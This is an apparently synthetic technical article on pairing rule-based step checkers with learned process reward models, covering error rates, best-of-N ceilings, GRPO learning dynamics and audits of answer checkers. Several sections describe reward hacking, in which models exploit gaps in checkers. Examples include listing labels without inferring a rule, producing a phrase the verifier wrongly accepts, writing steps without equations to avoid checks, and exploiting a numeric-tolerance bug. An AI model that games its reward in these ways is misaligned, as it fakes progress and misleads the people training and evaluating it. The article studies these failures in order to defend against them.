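# Rule-based step checkers as a guard against false positives in learned process reward models

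## What process reward models and rule-based step checkers do

Large language models solve problems in mathematics and programming by writing a chain of intermediate steps and then an answer. Developers want to score these chains automatically, both to pick the best of several attempts and to train the model further by reinforcement learning, which makes attempts with a higher reward more likely. One kind of scorer is the process reward model (PRM), a model trained on examples to score each step of a chain. A PRM sometimes approves a wrong step, and a language model trained on its scores can learn to produce more such steps. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but the model gets no better at the intended task.

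A rule-based step checker is a program, much simpler than a PRM, that tests a defined property of one step, such as whether an equation holds. It always gives the same result on the same formal input. Some systems use a checker alongside the PRM and give no credit to anything that fails the check, however high the PRM's score.

A small word problem shows how the parts differ. A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each, sells 30 rolls and gives 6 to a neighbour. How many rolls remain? The right answer is 12, since 48 − 36 = 12. Suppose a model writes this solution:

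1. Six trays of eight rolls make 42 rolls.
2. The rolls that remain are those she neither sold nor gave away.
3. 42 − 30 = 12.
4. So 12 rolls remain.

The result of step 1 is six rolls too low, and step 3 leaves out the six rolls for the neighbour. The errors cancel, so the final answer is right.

An outcome check tests only the final answer (or, for code, the finished program), so it compares 12 with 12 and accepts. A PRM scores each step. Suppose the scores are 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9 (invented for illustration), and any score above 0.5 counts as approval. This PRM has caught the bad subtraction in step 3 but missed the bad multiplication in step 1. An arithmetic checker can run only on step 3, the one step that contains an equation. It evaluates 42 − 30, gets 12, and accepts the step. Its coverage, the share of steps on which it can give a verdict, is one in four.

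The checker can test step 1 only after something converts "six trays of eight rolls make 42 rolls" into 6 × 8 = 42, which the checker then rejects. This conversion is the translation step, and a language model often performs it. A check that depends on it is no longer fully deterministic, because the same sentence may yield different formulas on different runs. If the formula is wrong, even a correct verdict on it is of little use.

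A false positive is a wrong step or solution that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong items accepted. A false negative is a correct item that the verifier rejects, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct items rejected. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, define both rates against the reward that the designer intends. For the baker's solution, the outcome check made no error if the designer wants right answers, but it produced a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning. For whole chains, *Verify to Amplify* (2026) makes a similar distinction based on position. A verifier makes a soundness mistake when it places the first faulty step too late or misses it, and a completeness mistake when it places that step too early. Only the first faulty step counts, because everything after it rests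 on a bad premise.

### Why right answers are not enough

Right answers with flawed reasoning, as in the bread-roll problem, turn up at a noticeable rate in real data. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) examined a widely used collection of model-written solutions whose makers had verified only the final answers. They ran their trained step verifier eight times on each of about 674,000 mathematical entries and flagged the 53,700 for which at least six runs reported an error. Human experts read a sample of 50 flagged entries and upheld 88% of the verdicts. Multiplying the flagged share, about 8%, by 88% suggests that about 7.0% of these entries contain flawed reasoning.

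Because the experts read only 50 cases, the 88% is uncertain by roughly nine percentage points either way, so the same evidence would fit any estimate from about 6.3% to 7.7%. The estimate also leaves out flawed solutions that the verifier missed, so it is better read as a lower bound. The experts recorded logical errors in the process in 24 of the 50 cases. In another 19, the solution had altered the problem or added a condition to it, which a program that tests equations cannot detect.

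Training on final answers does not reliably improve the reasoning either. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 puzzle-like tasks with a reward for the answer alone. They cut the written reasoning short at successive points to measure how much the model's answer depended on it. They also measured whether a second model could recover the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. Dependence fell on 19 tasks and recoverability on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Neither measure tests whether the steps are correct, but the results suggest, indirectly, that answer scores can rise without the steps improving.

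### How a PRM learns to score steps

Most PRMs start from an existing language model. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a single number. The number at the end of each step is that step's score. In training, a step with score r and label y, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, receives a penalty of −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]. The baker's step 1 should be labeled 0, so its score of 0.8 would give a penalty of 1.61, while a score of 0.2 would give 0.22. Other PRMs write a critique of the step before they score it, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls these generative.

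Much depends on the quality of the labels. Human annotators are the oldest source, used since the first papers on process supervision. They typically mark each step as incorrect, neutral or correct. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the mark concerns the step itself and need not reflect whether the solution is on the right path. A 2022 paper compared this method with outcome supervision, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) supplied PRM800K, a set of human step labels that researchers still use for training.

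Because human labels are expensive, many developers estimate them from sampled continuations. A model completes the solution several times from the end of a given step (Zhang and colleagues used eight completions). A "hard" label marks the step correct if any completion reaches the known answer, and a "soft" label is the share of completions that do. These labels can be wrong. In the baker's problem, a completion that starts from step 1's "42 rolls" may still reach 12, either by recomputing the total as 48 or by leaving out the neighbour, as step 3 does. One such completion in eight is enough for a hard label to mark the false step correct. Zhang and colleagues also object in principle that the procedure measures the solution's chance of success from that point on, rather than whether the step is correct. In their tests, PRMs trained on such labels were worse at locating wrong steps than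 PRMs trained on human labels.

The remaining source of step labels is another language model, prompted to judge each step. Zhang and colleagues combined these judgments with sampled continuations and kept a solution for training only where both methods agreed on the location of the error. This filter kept about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on the full set of model-judged labels.

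Ranking whole solutions requires one number per solution. The common choices are the minimum of the step scores, their product, and the score of the last step. For the baker these are 0.4, about 0.26 and 0.9, so the last-step rule would give a high score to a solution that is wrong in two ways. Zhang and colleagues found that the minimum or the product suits PRMs trained on human or model-judged labels, while the last step suits those trained on continuations, where the final estimate already accounts for the whole solution. They add that scoring with a PRM in this way departs from its original purpose. The most common use of these numbers is best-of-N, in which a system samples N solutions and submits the one that the verifier ranks highest.

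### What each kind of checker certifies

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides verifiers into symbolic, learned and hybrid types. It counts answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers as symbolic. For reasoning steps, the useful way to compare these verifiers is by what a pass from each establishes.

| Kind of checker | What a pass certifies | What it leaves open |
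|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic evaluation | Both sides of a numerical equation are equal | Whether these were the right numbers to combine |
| Computer algebra | Two symbolic expressions are equivalent under stated assumptions | Whether the expression describes the problem |
| SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can hold together | A conclusion follows from the premises as encoded | Whether the encoding matches the problem |
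| Proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle | A proof establishes a formal statement | Whether that statement expresses the intended claim |
| Compiler or type checker | A program is well formed and its data types fit together | What the program computes |
| Tests | A program gives the expected output on the inputs tried | Its behaviour on all other inputs |

The last column shows where invalid steps get through. An arithmetic evaluator can check very reliably whether 42 − 30 equals 12, but it does not check whether 30 was the right number to subtract. A checker may therefore almost never err on the property it tests and still pass many invalid steps. For example, suppose that 20 of 100 wrong steps contain a false equation and the other 80 contain a true but irrelevant one. The evaluator judges all 100 equations correctly but passes 80 of the wrong steps, so its false-positive rate on steps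 is 80%.

Stronger tools narrow this gap, but they require the problem to be encoded formally. An SMT solver could catch the error in the baker's step 3 if it were given these premises: the total is 6 × 8, 30 rolls were sold, 6 were given away, and the remainder is the total minus the rolls sold and given away. The solver would find that these premises do not imply that the remainder is the total minus 30. But the encoding usually comes from a language model, so the translation step reintroduces the risk that the solver removed. Proof assistants have the same limit, even though their standard of proof is far more demanding. As Gupta and Joshi note, Lean's core certifies the proof of the formal statement but not that the statement matches the original problem.

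A trained system can also learn to exploit the difference between what a checker tests and what it is meant to test. Gupta and Joshi report this on a logic benchmark where models were supposed to infer a general rule from examples. The deterministic checker worked as written, but it tested only the labels that the rule predicted, and models trained against it learned to list the labels one by one without inferring any rule.

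### The false-positive floor

A PRM and a checker can each catch some errors that the other misses. In the baker's solution, the PRM missed the multiplication error, which a checker can catch after translation, but it flagged the subtraction, which the checker passed. There is some experimental evidence that a checker can catch arithmetic errors a learned model misses. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, found that a one-billion-parameter model grew steadily worse at verifying sums of three-digit numbers as the sums got longer, and that letting it write and run code removed most of the decline.

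The false-positive floor is the rule that anything failing the deterministic check earns no credit, whatever its learned score. The phrase is not an established term, and it does not mean a minimum rate of false positives. If step 1 is translated, the baker's solution earns no credit under this rule, even though the PRM gives that step 0.8. Without the translation, the rule has no effect here because the only equation is true.

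The designer must decide whether steps without a verdict pass or fail by default. If they pass, the checker can't guard against false positives on those steps. Failing them would reject three of the baker's four steps, along with the corresponding steps of a correct solution.

Some combinations also depend on how training uses the reward. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples several solutions to the same problem and compares their rewards. Each solution's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four solutions with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training makes the first two more likely, including any false positive among them. If all four get 0, every advantage is 0 and the reward gives no training signal. This is common on hard problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that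 a model with 1.5 billion parameters had no rewarded sample before training on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions.

Designers have arranged the two parts in four ways.

- The checker can hold a veto before the learned score counts, as in the system of Kang and colleagues, which multiplies the score by 0 or 1.
- The learned score can rank solutions only within the groups that the rule has set, as in the method of Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, which keeps rejected solutions in a band of rewards around 0 and accepted ones in a band around 1.
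- The learned score can apply only where the rule gives no signal, as in the method of Agrawal and colleagues, which turns to the PRM when every sampled solution has failed.
- The checker can label the PRM's training data, as in FoVer, a system that Zheng and colleagues describe as using the SMT solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle to mark wrong steps.

Only the veto is strictly a floor. In Tao and colleagues' method, a rejected solution can still score slightly above zero, and in Agrawal and colleagues' method, the model learns from the PRM's scores for solutions that have all failed the rule. Both methods use a check of the final answer as their rule, so neither would catch the baker's solution. Tao and colleagues' learned model also scores whole responses, whereas a PRM scores steps. Kang and colleagues' system does test a solution's calculations, but a small language model writes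 the test code and interprets its output, so the veto is only as dependable as that model. When a checker labels training data, the formal tool runs before the PRM is deployed, and the trained PRM can still approve a step that the tool would have rejected.

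## What the mathematics predicts when a checker and a learned model are combined

The simplest combination to analyse is the veto. Suppose it applies to single steps, and steps the checker cannot test pass by default. The combined system then accepts only steps that the PRM approved, so it cannot add wrong steps or recover correct ones that the PRM rejected. Compared with the PRM alone, the false-positive rate therefore cannot rise and the false-negative rate cannot fall.

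This holds however the two parts' errors are related, but it depends on two conditions. First, the PRM's approval threshold must stay the same. A designer who trusts the checker and lowers the threshold may end up with more false positives than before. Second, the steps must stay the same, which they don't during training because the model keeps changing the steps it writes.

The argument gives the direction of the change but not its size, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Of 1,000 steps, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. The PRM accepts 90% of the right steps and 30% of the wrong ones, so it makes 720 correct approvals and 60 false positives. The checker can test 80 of the 200 wrong steps and catches 76 of those 80. It also rejects 2% of the right steps, perhaps because of a bad translation.

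Of the 200 wrong steps, this checker can test 80, and it catches 76 of those, or 95%. It passes the 4 that it misses and the 120 that it cannot test, so its false-positive rate is 124 in 200, or 62%. If its errors are independent of the PRM's, it also passes 62% of the PRM's 60 false positives, which leaves about 37. But if the PRM's mistakes are mostly of a kind that the checker cannot test, and only 6 of the 60 are testable, the checker catches 5.7 of them on average and about 54 remain.

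| | PRM alone | With veto, independent errors | With veto, 6 of 60 testable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right steps accepted, of 800 | 720 | 705.6 | 705.6 |
| Wrong steps accepted, of 200 | 60 | 37.2 | 54.3 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 18.6% | 27.2% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Precision (share of accepted steps that are right) | 92.3% | 95.0% | 92.9% |

The two columns on the right describe the same PRM and checker, with the same separate error rates. Those rates would allow as few as zero false positives to remain, if the checker could test and catch all 60, or as many as 60, if it could test none of them.

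Adding the checker raises precision only if it removes a larger share of the PRM's false positives than of its correct approvals. Here the checker removes 2% of the correct approvals, so it must remove more than 2% of the 60 false positives, which means at least two steps. A checker with low coverage can meet this condition if it rarely rejects correct steps, but one that relies on an unreliable translation may not.

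### How false rejections add up over a solution

Even a 2% false-negative rate per step removes many correct solutions if one failed step disqualifies the whole solution. If errors are independent, a correct ten-step solution passes every check with probability 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the checker discards nearly a fifth of correct ten-step solutions. At twenty steps, it discards about a third.

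Losses are close to their worst when false rejections are independent across steps. If each of ten steps has a 2% risk of false rejection, at most 20% of correct solutions are rejected, so at least 80% survive. If the false rejections cluster, for instance because the translator always fails on the same notation, up to 98% survive. The losses then fall on particular kinds of problem, which can matter more than the average when the surviving solutions become training data.

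The PRM's false rejections add up in the same way, but much faster. If the PRM accepts 90% of correct steps, it would approve every step in only about 35% of correct ten-step solutions, and the checker's veto would lower this to 28%. This is one reason to rank solutions by PRM score instead of requiring the PRM to approve every step, and to keep that requirement for a checker that rarely makes mistakes.

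### The ceiling on best-of-N

Sampling more solutions can make up for false rejections, because a later correct solution may be accepted, but not for false positives. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this point about unit tests. Resampling does not lower the chance that an accepted program is wrong, so false positives cap accuracy at any compute budget.

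Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let p be the chance that one sampled solution is correct, τ the true-positive rate (the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts) and f the false-positive rate. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and it is accepted at all with probability s = a + f(1 − p). The system draws N solutions and submits a random one of those accepted. If it accepts none, that counts as a failure. The chance of submitting a correct solution is

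(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the N samples is accepted, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the chance that an accepted sample is correct. It does not depend on N, so drawing more samples cannot raise the overall probability above a/s.

If the model solves a problem 20% of the time and τ = 0.9, then at f = 0.30, a is 0.18 and s is 0.42, so the ceiling is about 43%. At f = 0.05, s falls to 0.22 and the ceiling rises to about 82%. In the last column below, the filter that achieves the lower false-positive rate also discards 18% of the correct solutions, as in the ten-step calculation, so τ falls to about 0.74.

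| Samples drawn | f = 0.30, τ = 0.90 | f = 0.05, τ = 0.90 | f = 0.05, τ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 15% |
| 4 | 38% | 52% | 44% |
| 16 | 43% | 80% | 76% |
| No limit | 43% | 82% | 79% |

The stricter filter only lowers the success rate when the system draws a single sample. With sixteen samples, it nearly doubles the success rate, even though discarding correct solutions takes away a few points. The case for a floor is therefore strongest when the system can draw many samples.

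The formula applies to one problem at a time, and the ceiling is lower on harder problems. If the model solves a problem only 2% of the time, the ceiling at f = 0.05 and τ = 0.9 is about 27%, because wrong candidates far outnumber right ones. Benchmark averages hide these differences between problems. Iyengar reports that one eight-billion-parameter model solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, it would have a 96% chance of getting at least one right answer in ten tries. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

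Differences in difficulty also explain why more sampling can do harm when a wrong submission is worse than none. Extra samples soon stop helping on easy problems because the system has already accepted an answer. On hard problems, they keep turning abstentions into submissions, most of which are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten when false positives were penalized.

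### Submitting the highest score

Most systems with a PRM submit the highest-scoring solution rather than a random accepted one. As N grows, that solution's score gets closer to the top of the score range, and Iyengar proves that the success rate approaches the precision at the top of the range instead of the average precision a/s.

This can be better or worse than a random choice. Suppose again that 20% of solutions are correct, and that 10% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones reach the highest score band (invented numbers). Wrong solutions are four times as common overall, so they make up two thirds of that band, and success tends towards 33%. If a checker rejects half of these wrong solutions, the limit rises to 50%. If the checker cannot test any of them, the limit stays at 33%, however many lower-scoring wrong solutions it removes. When a system submits the top-scoring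 solution, a checker therefore helps only to the extent that it catches the errors the PRM scores highest.

The same point holds for thresholds. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of correct solutions accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The ceiling a/s depends on the verifier only through the ratio τ/f. With unlimited samples, a designer can use a very strict threshold, so the curve's steepness near zero false positives is what matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that supports this and add that that part of the curve cannot be predicted from measurements at small budgets.

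*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a system that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts a solution, and measures how far its success rate falls short of the best achievable. When nothing restricts which solutions the system may favour, the shortfall in the notation above is (1 − p)(1 − pJ/s), where J = τ − f. For p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.30, the shortfall is 57%, the difference between 100% and the 43% ceiling.

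The analysis also covers systems that must stay close to the model's original mix of solutions. As a tight limit is loosened, the shortfall first grows, because the ideal moves further from what the model naturally writes. It may then shrink if J is high enough, and finally it levels off. A better verifier therefore brings its full benefit only when the system is free to move far enough from the original mix.

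### The theorem behind tool-based filtering

Kang and colleagues support their veto with a theorem about best-of-N selection (Theorem 5.3). They assume that each answer the model writes is equally likely to be right or wrong. The verifier scores each answer 0 or 1, and it misjudges fewer than half of the right answers and fewer than half of the wrong ones. The system then picks at random among the answers with the top score, even if that score is 0. Under these assumptions, for any N of two or more, the system selects a right answer more often when the verifier rejects a larger share of wrong answers. A tool that filters out wrong solutions raises that share, so it should improve selection.

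The proof treats τ, the rate at which right answers are accepted, as fixed. A veto keeps it fixed only if the checker never rejects a right answer that the learned model would have accepted. But τ fell when Kang and colleagues added the tool to a small verifier that writes out its reasoning. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, τ dropped from 0.776 to 0.743, mainly because the model sometimes wrote faulty test code, while precision rose from 0.615 to 0.767. Together with the accuracies they report, these figures imply that the false-positive rate fell from about 18% to 8%.

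If τ can change in the theorem's setting, the verifier matters with two candidates only when one is right and the other wrong, and the success rate is 1/2 + (τ − f)/4. With very many candidates, the success rate approaches τ/(τ + f). Kang and colleagues' measured rates would raise success from 64.9% to 66.5% with two candidates and from 81% to 90% with very many. The theorem's conclusion therefore still holds for this filter, even though the filter violates its assumption.

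A filter that rejects some correct solutions can slightly lower success when there are few candidates, even if it slightly raises success when there are many. Suppose it lowers f from 0.30 to 0.25 but also lowers τ from 0.90 to 0.80. Success falls from 65% to about 64% with two candidates but rises from 75% to 76% with very many. Kang and colleagues describe their analysis as idealised and conceptual, and they acknowledge that the tool cannot recover correct solutions once it has rejected them.

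### The factor J in training

Suppose that in training an accepted solution earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one 0. A correct solution then earns τ on average, which is 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong solution earns f. The gap between them is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate,

a quantity that statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect verifier has J = 1. One that accepts right and wrong solutions equally often has J = 0, and one that prefers wrong solutions has a negative J.

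Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trace this factor through GRPO. Subtracting the group's mean removes whatever reward right and wrong solutions earn alike. Dividing by the standard deviation σ then leaves an average advantage gap of J/σ between them. If b is the probability that the model writes a wrong solution to a given problem, and η is the learning rate, b changes over time as

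db/dt = −η (J/σ) b²(1 − b)².

Everything on the right except J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. When J is positive, wrong solutions die out, and errors in the reward only delay this. When J is zero, nothing improves, and when J is negative, wrong solutions take over. Improvement also requires that the model sometimes gets the problem right, since at b = 1 the change is zero under any verifier.

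For the problem that the model solves 20% of the time, the advantage gap is 2.5 with a perfect verifier. With τ = 0.9, it is about 2.1 at f = 0.05 and 1.2 at f = 0.30. A veto widens this gap if the drop in f outweighs the loss in τ. For the invented set of 1,000 steps, J rises from 0.60 to 0.70 if the errors are independent, but only to 0.61 if the checker can test just six of the PRM's false positives.

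False rejections also slow learning late in training. If the verifier never rejects a correct solution, the rewards become nearly identical as wrong solutions grow rare. Dividing the rewards by their shrinking standard deviation magnifies the few remaining differences, and b falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. If the verifier rejects some correct solutions, the rewards stay spread out even when almost every solution is correct, and b then falls only as 1/t. A veto that discards some correct solutions can therefore slow late training even if it raises J.

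Gupta and Joshi note that scaling by J is exact when GRPO only subtracts the mean, and that dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor. A more serious simplification is that the analysis assumes errors are random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if, among equally correct solutions, its occurrence doesn't depend on the problem or the wording. An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the problem and the solution, such as a keyword or a near-miss answer. Error rates stay constant when errors are random, because a model cannot learn to cause them, but they may change when errors are systematic, because the model may learn to produce the features that trigger them.

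An example shows why this breaks the prediction. Suppose that of 1,000 sampled solutions, 200 are correct, 790 are wrong in ordinary ways, and 10 are wrong and contain a certain phrase. The verifier accepts every correct solution and, by mistake, everything with the phrase. Its false-positive rate is 10 in 800, or 1.25%, so J is almost 0.99 and the formula predicts steady learning. But solutions with the phrase earn the same reward as correct ones, so training suppresses only the ordinary errors. Eventually every remaining wrong solution contains the phrase, which makes the false-positive rate 100% and J 0. How many correct solutions remain depends on whether it is easier for the model to solve the problem or to write the phrase, which J does not measure.

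Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may drift. If they do, the equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment. Gupta and Joshi found no equivalent theory for errors that depend on the response and that a model can exploit. In controlled training runs by Egashira and colleagues, the initial error rate did not predict whether performance would level off or collapse. In one comparison, performance collapsed with the verifier that made fewer errors but only leveled off with the one that made more. But not every real flaw is exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that false positives did not multiply in training with a leaky but still informative test suite, which is what the theory predicts for positive J.

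A false-positive floor removes the reward for exploiting a PRM error if the checker can test the steps where it occurs. The floor may also create a new exploit. If untestable steps pass by default, a model can avoid the checker by writing steps without equations, and measuring J before training would not reveal this.

### Wrong steps accepted and right steps rejected

Some systems apply the verifier while the model is writing. They sample a next step, keep it if it passes, and sample again if it fails. A false rejection requires one more attempt, while a false positive leaves a wrong step in the solution that all later steps build on.

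Using the invented rates, suppose that 80% of proposed steps are right and the system retries until one passes. The probability that a kept step is right then equals the precision. With the PRM alone, precision is 92.3%, so all ten steps of a solution are right about 45% of the time. The veto raises this to 60% if errors are independent, but only to 48% if just six false positives are testable. The 2% of right steps that the checker rejects no longer disqualify the solution and only require more sampling.

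*Verify to Amplify* generalizes this asymmetry to learned step verifiers. In its model, a verifier sees problems and reasoning chains in any order, including one chosen by an adversary, and learns from its mistakes. The verifier has a limit on soundness mistakes, such as accepting a wrong step, and must keep its total mistakes as low as possible within that limit. A limit of zero forces it to reject any step it is unsure about. The paper derives the best possible trade-off and shows that for some kinds of verifier, allowing one more soundness mistake can remove an arbitrarily large number of completeness mistakes.

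In the paper's analysis of generation, a model with even a small chance of writing a correct next step can produce fully correct chains far more often with repeated sampling and filtering than it would alone. How often a wrong chain gets through depends on the verifier's soundness mistakes, which supports placing more weight on preventing them.

Completeness mistakes can still do harm. *Verify to Amplify* constructs a case in which an early false rejection pushes the model towards a different kind of solution, containing a wrong step that was very rare in the verifier's training data. A checker that rejects correct steps could likewise steer the search towards solutions that the PRM judges less well. The theory also assumes that an expert could judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. It does not consider whether the steps make progress, so a chain of true but useless equations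 would satisfy it.

### Coverage and dependence between errors

The size of every gain derived here depends on how many of the PRM's false positives the checker can test and on how the errors of the two parts are related, neither of which can be derived mathematically. The gain could plausibly be larger or smaller than it would be if the errors were independent. If the PRM is weak at arithmetic, its false positives will mostly be steps that an arithmetic checker is good at testing, and the veto will remove more of them than independence predicts. If its false positives are mostly steps that are calculated correctly but irrelevant, the checker will pass nearly all of them.

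There is evidence that learned judges' errors overlap heavily. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. If each judge accepted 30% of wrong answers independently of the others, only about 1% would be accepted by six or more. Adding judges can then make matters worse, because a majority vote lowers the best-of-N ceiling whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

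A rule-based checker provides a different kind of second check because, unlike a language model, it is not biased toward plausible prose. But when a language model translates the steps for the checker, the checker and the reward model may still miss some of the same errors. For example, if the translator reads "six trays of eight rolls make 42 rolls" and writes 6 × 8 = 48, it has corrected the error, so the checker cannot find it.

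Measuring how much a floor helps requires running the PRM and the checker on the same labelled steps, then counting how many of the PRM's false positives and how many of its correct approvals the checker rejects. Separate error rates are not enough because they don't show how the two sets of errors overlap. Iyengar takes a similar approach to whole solutions, estimating verifier errors from a labelled pilot with typically 8 to 64 samples per problem. The counts would need to be repeated during training, because the model's solutions change and the overlap may change with them.

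## Measured error rates of rule-based and learned verifiers

Researchers measure a verifier's error rates by running it on a fixed set of outputs whose correctness they know and counting the wrong verdicts. Five such audits of rule-based checkers in mathematics, from 2025 and 2026, all tested programs that compare a final answer with an answer key. Because these programs check outcomes, their error rates do not carry over directly to step checkers, but the audits show how deterministic programs go wrong. For PRMs, researchers can use benchmarks with labelled steps.

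Published error rates are not always directly comparable because papers use different denominators. Some divide errors by the number of wrong or right items, while others divide by the number of all items, accepted items or rejected items. This choice can make the same verifier look much better or worse.

### Checkers that compare final answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three checkers that developers commonly use in training. They took 1,000 problems from each of four math training sets and had language models write two answers to each problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the answer key. Its judgments agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 1,000 sampled examples (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93).

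The results below are for answers written by one strong model. Recall is the share of correct answers that a checker accepts, so the false-negative rate is 1 minus recall. LaTeX is the markup language models usually use to write formulas.

| Checker | Method | Recall on the four mathematics sets | Average false-negative rate | False-negative rate on general science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | Mostly string matching | 0.78 to 0.92 | 14% | 65% |
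| Qwen-Math | Interprets LaTeX | 0.86 to 0.95 | 8% | 42% |
| Math-Verify (Hugging Face) | Interprets LaTeX | 0.88 to 0.95 | 7% | 53% |

Some of the rejected answers differed from the key only in form. One gave an angle as 45° where the key had π/4, and another gave n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the key had the equivalent binomial coefficient. The rules had lower recall on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only those models can solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. A checker's false-negative rate may therefore rise as training improves the model.

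All three checkers had a precision of about 99% or higher on the mathematics sets, but the share of wrong answers a checker accepts can still exceed 1% at that precision. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and a checker accepts 720 of these and 7 of the wrong ones. Its precision is 99%, but its false-positive rate is 7 in 200, or 3.5%. Math-Verify's false-positive rate is an estimated 0.5% to 2%, depending on the problem set. This estimate is possible because Huang and colleagues also report how a random guesser performs on the answers that Math-Verify did not accept, which indicates how many of those were right.

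*TinyV* (2025) looked for false negatives by re-examining answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models judged each answer, and the audit counted a rejection as false only if both found the answer correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct. The false-negative rate is instead the share of correct answers that were rejected, which would be about 16% if the checker had accepted twice as many answers as it rejected, all of them correct. The most common causes of false rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

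### How much depends on the configuration

Both of these audits rely on language models for the ground truth. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this by constructing answers whose correctness is certain. It applies 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers. Some transformations, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction differently, preserve the meaning, so any rejection is a false negative. Others change the meaning, so any acceptance is a false positive. The audit produced 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations.

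| Configuration | Equivalent answers accepted | Inputs with a verdict | Off-by-one answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Cascade ending in SymPy, a computer-algebra library | 87.3% | 87.3% | 16.0% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 0% |

The last two rows show the same library with different settings, yet the two configurations gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs. Most failures had little to do with mathematics. In Math-Verify's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of failures, and a full stop after a correct answer could be enough to get it rejected.

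About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic, because some forms, such as sets and intervals, are rare in real data. Without them, acceptance rates ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%. Xin describes the ordering as unchanged, but the string normalizer fell from 95.2% to 87.8%, slightly below the SymPy cascade. The large spread between configurations is therefore better supported than the ranking of the top ones. These rates also don't predict how many answers a checker would reject in practice, because models produce some of the transformed forms more often than others.

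The SymPy cascade made no mistakes on the equivalent answers it judged. It returned no verdict on the other 12.7%, usually because it failed to parse the input. If unparsed answers get no reward by default, these become false negatives. Xin also warns against counting crashes as correct rejections, which would give a checker that crashes on every wrong answer a false-positive rate of 0%.

The cascade produces false positives because it accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference. It rejects 1,001 when the reference is 1,000, an error of 0.1%, but accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, an error of exactly 0.01%. In the audit, it rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers to references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 to references of 10,000 or more. The overall false positive rate of 16% therefore reflects how many references in the sample were large. A model trained against this checker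 would always earn the same reward for answering 10,001 as for the correct answer of 10,000.

### Finding false positives by fuzzing

Fuzzing is a software testing method in which a program generates many awkward inputs to expose bugs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied it to verifiers. Ray started with a deliberately bad mathematics checker that accepted any response whose first number was the right answer, then added checks one at a time. Each run contained 200 generated responses, 120 of them wrong.

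| Checker after each addition | Wrong responses accepted, of 120 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the first number | 100 | 83% |
| Requires a marked final answer | 28 | 23% |
| Also rejects contradictory final answers | 28 | 23% |
| Also compares numbers with a tight tolerance | 0 | 0% |

Requiring a marked final answer removed 72 of the 100 false positives, while the contradiction check removed none of those left at that stage. Ray points out that the final 0% applies only to these generated cases. The fuzzer generates the kinds of error that its author thought of, and the stricter checker was written with the same kinds in mind. Even if the cases were a random sample of similar errors, zero in 120 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%.

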